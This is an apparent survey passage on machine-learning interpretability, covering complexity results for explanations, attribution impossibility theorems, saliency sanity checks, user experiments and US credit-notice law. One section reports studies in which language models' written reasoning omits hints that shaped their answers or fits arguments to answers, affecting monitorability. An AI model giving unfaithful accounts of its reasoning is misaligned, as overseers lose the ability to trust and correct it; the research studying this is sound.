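Lipton disputed the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, gave that belief a precise meaning by asking how much computing it takes to answer certain questions about a prediction. They consider models whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. For the applicant whom the lender refused because she scored 2 points on its card, the questions come out like this:

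- *Smallest change.* How few facts would have to differ to flip the decision? One is enough, because she would get the loan if she used less than half of her credit.
- *Smallest sufficient reason.* What is the smallest set of her facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the rest of her record contains? The answer is her new account and her heavy credit use. Together they give 2 points, and nobody with a new account can earn the deduction for an old one.
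- *Count of completions.* If the lender knew only that she uses over half of her credit, how many ways of filling in the rest of the card would lead to a refusal? There are 12 ways, and 9 of them do.

A person can answer all of these questions from a five-line card, but the proofs concern how the work grows with the size of the model. A question is easy if some method can answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is hard if no such method exists, assuming that P ≠ NP or something similar, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. For example, trying every subset of 50 facts would mean checking about a million billion subsets.

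| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Count of completions | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

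A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can merge again, and the diagrams in the table never test the same fact twice on one path. In a linear classifier, each fact has a fixed effect, so one can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and flip them in that order until the decision changes. In a tree, one can work up from the leaves, recording at each node the fewest changes that would lead to a different answer. Neither method works for a neural network, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others.

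The path an applicant takes through a decision tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may contain tests that did not matter. Finding the shortest reason is hard even for a single tree, which is one of two less expected entries. The other is that counting completions is hard for linear classifiers, because it resembles counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Counting is easy if the classifier's weights are small whole numbers, like the points on the lender's card, rather than finely graded.

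The common belief therefore holds in the sense that networks are never easier than the other two classes and are usually harder. Trees are easier than linear classifiers on one question and harder on another. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the idea that depth matters. For networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, under a further unproved assumption.

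This does not refute Lipton's argument, which was about size and inputs that mean nothing to people. A linear model with a million anonymous inputs still counts as easy here. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. They also note that their results describe the worst case, so a computer may answer a "hard" question quickly for the particular model a lender uses.

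### Ensembles and additive models

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) analysed ensembles, such as the lender's trees, in the same way and added a question about computing Shapley values. All of the questions are hard for ensembles of trees, even when each tree is small. The number of trees matters more than their size. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree, but the other questions become manageable when an ensemble has only a few trees. The running time grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 32 leaves give 32,768 combinations, whereas a thousand such trees give a number with more than 1,500 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. With linear classifiers, most of the questions become hard when just two are combined.

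For additive models such as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to find if each input takes one of a fixed set of values, such as ranges of credit use. If inputs can take any value, both are still easy to find for models with smooth curves but hard to find for models with curves built from boosted trees. The proofs cover models without joint terms, so an EBM that includes them may be harder to explain.

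Shapley values are a special case because how hard they are to compute depends on whether the lender wants to explain a score or a decision. In an additive model with fixed sets of values, they are easy to compute for the score and hard for the yes-or-no outcome. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds a similar gap for tree ensembles, where they are easier to compute if the trees' outputs are averaged than if each tree casts a vote. A lender using trees can therefore calculate exactly how much each input added to the trees' total, but perhaps not how much it contributed to a refusal. The paper also finds that even the simplest variant of Shapley values is hard to compute for neural networks.

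Accepting an approximate answer does not always make an explanation easier to compute. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review the results on counterfactuals and prove that, under certain assumptions, even an approximately smallest change is hard to find. For sufficient reasons, loosening the requirement can make the task harder. For a decision tree, it is easy to find a sufficient reason from which no fact can be dropped, but if the reason only has to hold with high probability, the task becomes NP-hard, according to earlier work summarised in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

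Artelt and colleagues address these results to policymakers as well as researchers. A rule requiring the lender to tell every refused applicant the *smallest* change that would get her the loan might be impossible to follow for some models. Requiring only *a* change that would work is more realistic, since the lender can check any proposed change by running the trees again.

### What an attribution leaves open

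Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, the applicant can do no better than guess from her Shapley values whether using less credit would lower her estimated risk. This is true even if the lender has computed the values exactly and they show that credit use added 0.10 to that estimate.

A model with a single input is enough to see why. Its Shapley value is then just the applicant's estimate minus the average estimate. Take two invented models that both put her risk at 27% and the average risk at 17%:

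| Credit use | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 29% |
| 60% (hers) | 27% | 27% |
| 65% | 29% | 25% |
| Average over all applicants | 17% | 17% |
| Shapley value for credit use | +0.10 | +0.10 |

If an applicant cuts her credit use slightly, her predicted risk falls under model A and rises under model B, but the attribution is the same for both. The attribution compares her with other applicants, who may be very different from her, while she wants to know how small changes in her own situation would affect her risk.

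The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, so its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average or baseline prediction.
- It is also *linear*: if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The input can take more than a few values, and at least some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about.
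- The family of models is flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in another way elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks are, but linear models are not.
- The user relies on the attribution alone.

Then, whatever rule the user adopts for reading the numbers, the share of real effects she is guaranteed to detect is no higher than the share of false alarms she must accept, so the rule guarantees no more than flipping a coin would. The theorem as stated does not cover the lender's trees, because their output moves in steps and the proof uses sloping lines, but the two-model example works equally well with steps.

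The "no better than guessing" result describes the worst case over all the models in the family, and the methods might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, and checked the predictions by changing the input and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near a case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

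As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs. Assuming that the output never changes too steeply, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of such reactions without a false alarm. The lender can answer the applicant's question with only one run, with her credit use set to 45%.

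*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that every input is ranked above or below every other. For example, if applicants with many credit cards also tend to use more of their credit, equally accurate models may rely on either input, as in a Rashomon set. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change between models, so it isn't stable. Leaving such inputs unranked against each other avoids the problem. The proof has a version written for Lean, so any doubts should concern its assumptions rather than its logic.

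### Scrambling the network

Lipton complained that researchers judged explanations by their appeal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that appearances could mislead. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any neural network, produced images strikingly similar to some published saliency maps.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks. The first applies the random-weights test described earlier to saliency maps. The researcher randomizes the weights, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backwards, and sees whether the map changes. In the second, she trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and again sees whether the map changes. This network can only memorize the labels, so it gets over 95% of the training pictures right but does no better than chance on new ones. In their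 example of medical scans, a map that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a picture of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. The outline persists because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so features of the input picture remain in the map.

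Later work has disputed both the failures and the passes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the failures to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and a correct map would then highlight the digit for both. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, a network was given two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to identify the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one.

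Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that pure noise scores excellently on the randomization check, since two random maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, because those layers cannot respond to anything the lower layers have already filtered out, such as the surface of a lake. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomization check but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients on a test that blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured how the prediction changed. They also cite other researchers who found that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if one keeps the signs.

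A failure is therefore evidence against a method only when the two networks rely on different parts of the picture. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with maps that don't depend on it. They doubt that the check can do more than rule out such maps, because both methods they tested passed it.

The same idea has produced uncomfortable results for sparse autoencoders, the tool that researchers use to look for concepts inside language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied them to trained models and to models with random weights, and several common quality scores did not always separate the two. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead, fixing parts of it at random values:

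| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing behaviour by editing units | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also made artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of these features but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the units correspond to anything real.

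### How often methods disagree

A lender can run a simpler check by explaining the same refusal with two methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, did this systematically, using measures based on what 25 data scientists told them they count as disagreement. Suppose two methods list these as the top three inputs for the refused applicant, with a plus for inputs that raise her risk:

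| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit use (+) | New account (+) |
| 2 | New account (+) | Credit use (+) |
| 3 | Late payments (−) | Recent applications (−) |

The two lists share two of three inputs, so *feature agreement* is 0.67. *Sign agreement* is also 0.67, because the shared inputs have the same sign in both lists. *Rank agreement* is 0, because no input holds the same position in both. The data scientists did not compare the numbers themselves, which are on different scales for different methods.

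Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods in pairs, 15 in all. On a neural network trained with seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

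For images, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether they scored patches of pixels or single pixels. LIME and SHAP both scored patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods that disagree may both be correct, as with the two charts of one income prediction described earlier. Molnar and colleagues generated 20 inputs and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then trained a boosted model, which found patterns in the noise. SHAP showed that the model relied on many of the inputs. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling an input's values worsens the model's predictions on new cases, showed that none of them helped. Which result a developer needs depends on whether they want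 to know what the model uses or what helps it predict. The disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found are harder to justify, because all six methods are meant to show which inputs mattered for one prediction, and users treat them as interchangeable.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but it would also remove disagreement as a warning sign. People who want to hide how a model works can make its attributions misleading, so an auditor should not rely on the lender's own explanations.

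### Language models' written reasons

When a language model writes out its reasoning, anyone can read the explanation. Researchers test it as they test saliency maps, by changing something and checking whether the explanation changes accordingly. In the experiments with planted hints described earlier, the models usually failed to mention the hint. If the hint changed the answer, this omission is strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete. An explanation that does mention the hint may still leave out other influences on the answer.

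Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. In experiments on Claude models described in *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake or reworded it, and then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, the model probably did not depend on that step. According to the paper, faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model, so a model's reasoning can be faithful on one kind of problem and unfaithful on another.

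Hints and inserted mistakes are artificial, and a model might behave better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without either, partly by checking whether they give the same answer to contradictory questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", and justifies each answer with a different argument, it has probably fitted the argument to the answer. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

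*Lie to Me* reports a similar advantage from an earlier comparison of three such models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with models not trained in this way. That comparison used only one collection of exam questions and one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. The three models are also well behind current ones. Many reasoning models now write a long draft before the answer that the user sees, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge. Another study cited in *Lie to Me* suggests that the draft may be more faithful than the answer. That would be a problem for a refused applicant, who would normally see only the answer.

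Even reasoning that passes such tests may be of little use to a supervisor, because a model can write nothing false and still omit the factor that mattered most. Some researchers therefore separate faithfulness from *monitorability*, which they found varied sharply between families of models. A lender that used a language model to assess applications could test for such omissions on its own cases. It could change one fact in a file, such as the applicant's postcode, and check whether the stated reason changed when the decision did.

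## Experiments with users and interviews with practitioners

To test whether an explanation helps loan officers make better decisions, researchers must give it to some officers, withhold it from others and compare their work. Depending on the experiment, they may ask officers to predict the model's output for an applicant (Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation), ask how much officers trust the model, record how often they follow its recommendations (their reliance on it), or count how many of their decisions are correct. In most of the experiments, these measures did not rise together.

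### Reading and simulating a model

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four ways of writing down a classifier: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which test a weighted sum of several inputs. Inexperienced users who solved problems with each format answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and said they were the easiest to use.

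A decision table for a simple lending rule might look like this:

| Late payment in past two years | Oldest account | Credit use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any age | Any level | Refuse |
| No | Under three years | Over 50% | Refuse |
| No | Under three years | 50% or less | Approve |
| No | Three years or more | Any level | Approve |

Exactly one row of a decision table fits each applicant, so the reader doesn't have to remember which earlier rules failed, as she does with an ordered rule list. This advantage probably shrinks as models grow, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in a full table, and a table with ten conditions has 1,024 rows.

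Reading a model correctly is useful to a lender only if it changes what people do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which had two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) for some and eight for others. Half of the participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the rest saw only the prediction. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so nearly all differences in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

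The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict for each apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two weights guessed the model's predictions best, but those who could see all eight did worse than people who saw no weights. Seeing the weights evidently helps people predict a model's output only when the model is small, which fits Lipton's argument that a linear model is not automatically simulatable.

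### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Participants who understood the small model did not use it any better. The model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, so staying close to its predictions would have improved their estimates. But they strayed from its predictions as far as people who had the eight-input black box did. They said they were more confident in the small model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States.

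The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the high weight on bathrooms made the model overprice them badly. For the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights corrected the price less than those who could not. Another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. Participants estimated that price less accurately with a model than without one, and least accurately when they could see the weights.

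This finding weakens the case that a readable scorecard will help officers catch its errors. The weights do reveal the fault, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used them to choose apartments whose prices the model would get wrong. But they were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

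In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate the weight each person gave to its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the small visible model and the large hidden one, even when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a "human expert". This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected the bad predictions as well as the other participants did. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting its predictions, unless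 they also saw the warning.

A lender could easily try both remedies. Officers could record their own judgement before seeing a score, and the software could flag applications unlike those the model learned from. The results may not apply to loan officers, though, because the participants were laypeople pricing apartments with one linear model. Those given the two-input version could also see six facts that it ignored, which may have made it seem crude.

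### More agreement without better judgement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed something odd about earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. The AI was much better at the task than the people were:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
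| Guessing a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In all of these cases, the model alone was the most accurate option. In such an experiment, an explanation can look helpful just by making people defer to the model more.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had picked out. The workers earned a bonus if they did clearly better than the AI.

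On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. Adding explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two.

The average hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the net effect is

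change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the rise in how often people accept its correct answers, and b is the rise in how often they accept its wrong ones. With p = 0.84, a rise of 1 percentage point in the first and 5 points in the second almost cancel out. If both rise by 5 points, accuracy improves by 3.4 points, although people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. An experiment has to report the two kinds of case separately to distinguish judgement from persuasion.

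Book reviews were an exception, where highlighting the words behind the AI's answer helped people most when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers learned to be wary of the AI because most of its errors on those reviews were obvious.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. The researchers also tested explanations written by a person, which gave the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of the workers who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the workers who saw the explanations made no more accurate decisions.

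### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals may do better than online workers, who have little at stake and no training. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients unaided and six with AI predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the predictions for three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

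| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

Clinicians in one study followed biased AI models even when the explanations highlighted irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the research team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. The clinicians became less accurate, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

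The experiment leaves open whether the explanations had an effect. They restored an estimated 2.3 points of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. The clinicians were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey instead of treating patients. Even so, the study rules out relying on such explanations as the main protection against a biased model.

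In a smaller experiment, using a model nobody had tampered with, AI predictions helped neurosurgeons read brain scans, but explanations added little. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that includes this experiment, rated it among only eight studies with a low risk of bias.

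The wider medical evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that explanations often had the intended effect of raising clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowering it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, and explanations sometimes made them accept more of the wrong ones.

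### Experiments that found a benefit

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the clearest success. Domain experts did tasks from their own work, some with only an AI's predictions and others with heatmaps explaining those predictions as well. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. This is strong evidence because both groups had AI help, so the difference has to come from the explanation.

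One plausible reason is that a factory inspector can check a heatmap against the product. If the heatmap marks a scratch, she can see whether there is one. A loan officer who learns that heavy credit use raised an applicant's estimated risk can't check whether the applicant will default. This can't be the only reason, though, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study could also see which areas the model relied on and still followed it.

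Other positive results are weaker than they look. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants received only correct advice, so p in the formula above was 1, and anything that made people more compliant would also have made them more accurate. The paper's discussion section includes the caveat that wrong advice could have had a different effect.

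Explanations can also appear to help when a study leaves out a comparison group. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared decisions people made with no help, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions improved decisions, but explanations added no clear benefit. Without the group that saw predictions alone, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

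Some experiments compare explanations with each other but don't measure decisions. In a study covered by the imaging review, 118 non-experts saw counterfactual images, LIME explanations or the output of a third method that highlights influential pixels. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. Given the results with beer reviews, it would be rash to infer that they would also make better diagnoses.

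### What the pooled results add

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so a single unusual task affects their results less. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Which of the two was better alone mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, perhaps because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule a machine.

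Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, reached a similar conclusion for classification tasks. Support from explainable AI improved performance, but the explanations were not the main reason, and the type of explanation hardly mattered. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains from explanations. For saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on features of the explanation.

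A newer analysis suggests the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Working with AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). A chatbot's explanation may well be more useful than a highlighted word, because the user can follow the argument and check each step.

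The result is still tentative. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in several ways. They report the advantage only in comparison with people working without AI, and those people would also gain from an AI that was merely more persuasive. Their analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it does not directly apply to the lender's card or its thousand trees.

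*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). Even a much stronger correlation would not show that explanations are good for users, since trust in a biased model does harm. A lender testing a new explanation should therefore measure its officers' decisions, including on some cases that the model gets wrong.

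### What practitioners do with explanations

Developers have more training than a typical participant in these experiments and more time to study a model. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how data scientists use two popular tools, SHAP and the additive models in InterpretML. The researchers observed 11 data scientists working with a dataset in which they had planted common faults, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One noticed that predicted income jumped at age 38, a planted fault, but accepted the jump because the chart showed it so clearly. The team included developers of InterpretML, who had no obvious reason to find fault with it. Bansal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can lead data scientists to trust a model too much when deciding whether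 to deploy it.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that most of the explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers debugging a model, rather than to the people affected by its decisions. Feature attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to calculate them.

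*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), based on 22 interviews in industry, describes interpretation as something colleagues do together. A data scientist and a subject expert compare what the model has learned with what each expected, partly to build trust in each other. Most experiments instead give one person one explanation and little time to decide. Colleagues who can question a chart may catch errors that someone working alone would miss.

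These samples are small, and what people say in interviews may differ from what they do. The interviews also predate the widespread use of language models at work. Still, they suggest that most experiments have tested a less common use of explanations. In the experiments, crowd workers and clinicians used explanations to decide single cases, while the engineers in Bhatt's interviews used them to find faults in a model. An engineer can check a suspicion by changing the data and retraining, so a misleading chart may waste an afternoon, but a loan officer usually has to decide without such a check.

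## Credit and banking: what lenders must explain to customers and supervisors

When a US bank uses a model to refuse a loan, it may have to explain itself to both the applicant and bank supervisors. The law entitles the applicant to the main reasons for the refusal, while supervisors look for evidence that the bank's own staff understand the model. Suppose the model scores the age of an applicant's car. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the lender to name "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason for the refusal. The lender does not have to justify the connection between her car and repaying a loan, even if she cannot see one. A supervisor would want that justification, and evidence that the pattern still holds, but would have little interest in this particular refusal.

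### The notice to the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, according to section 1002.9(b) as reproduced on the compliance site BankersOnline.

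Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and they must include every principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number but says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

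Many lenders decide in stages, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that uses a credit score from an outside company to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision.

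A lender that uses the five-line card can read the reasons directly from it, such as a new account and heavy credit use. A lender that uses the thousand trees needs a post hoc method, and the rule about factors actually scored limits which methods it can use. Rule lists that imitate the trees, and some versions of Shapley values, can attribute a decision to an input that the trees never use, such as age, so a notice based on them could name a factor that the lender did not score.

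### Two circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from doing so. Circular 2023-03 stated that lenders may not tick the nearest entry on Regulation B's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal, if it is not the real reason. Law360's *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black Box AI In Financial Services* describes both circulars as warnings that complex algorithms do not change a lender's obligations.

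The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The duty has not changed, because the circulars only interpreted the act and Regulation B, and the CFPB withdrew neither the regulation nor its commentary. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from an American research organisation, still lists specific and accurate notices among the legal requirements for machine-learning models used in lending. It also describes how lenders can check that an explanation technique is reliable in their own setting. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains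 how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A lender that cannot explain its tree-based models therefore still risks a lawsuit, although the CFPB has withdrawn its most direct statement on the subject.

### One score, two leading reasons

Even a lender with a readable model has to decide what counts as a principal reason. In an invented example, a scorecard gives more points for lower risk, unlike the earlier card. An applicant scores 30 points for card use and 20 for account age but needs 70 in total, so the lender refuses her.

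| | Card use | Account age |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 30 | 20 |
| Average for all applicants | 50 | 35 |
| Shortfall from the average | 20 | 15 |
| Maximum possible | 60 | 70 |
| Shortfall from the maximum | 30 | 50 |

Card use is the leading reason when points are measured from the average, but account age is when they are measured from the maximum. Both calculations are correct, but the maximum is a poor baseline because it favours factors on which nearly everyone loses points. The average applicant is 35 points short of the maximum for account age and only 10 short for card use, so lenders using this baseline would give a great many applicants account age as the main reason, regardless of what was unusual about their records.

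Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The commentary does not mention the maximum, so a lender that measured from it would have to show that the reasons usually came out much the same as with one of the averages. For this applicant, they do not when the comparison is with the average for all applicants.

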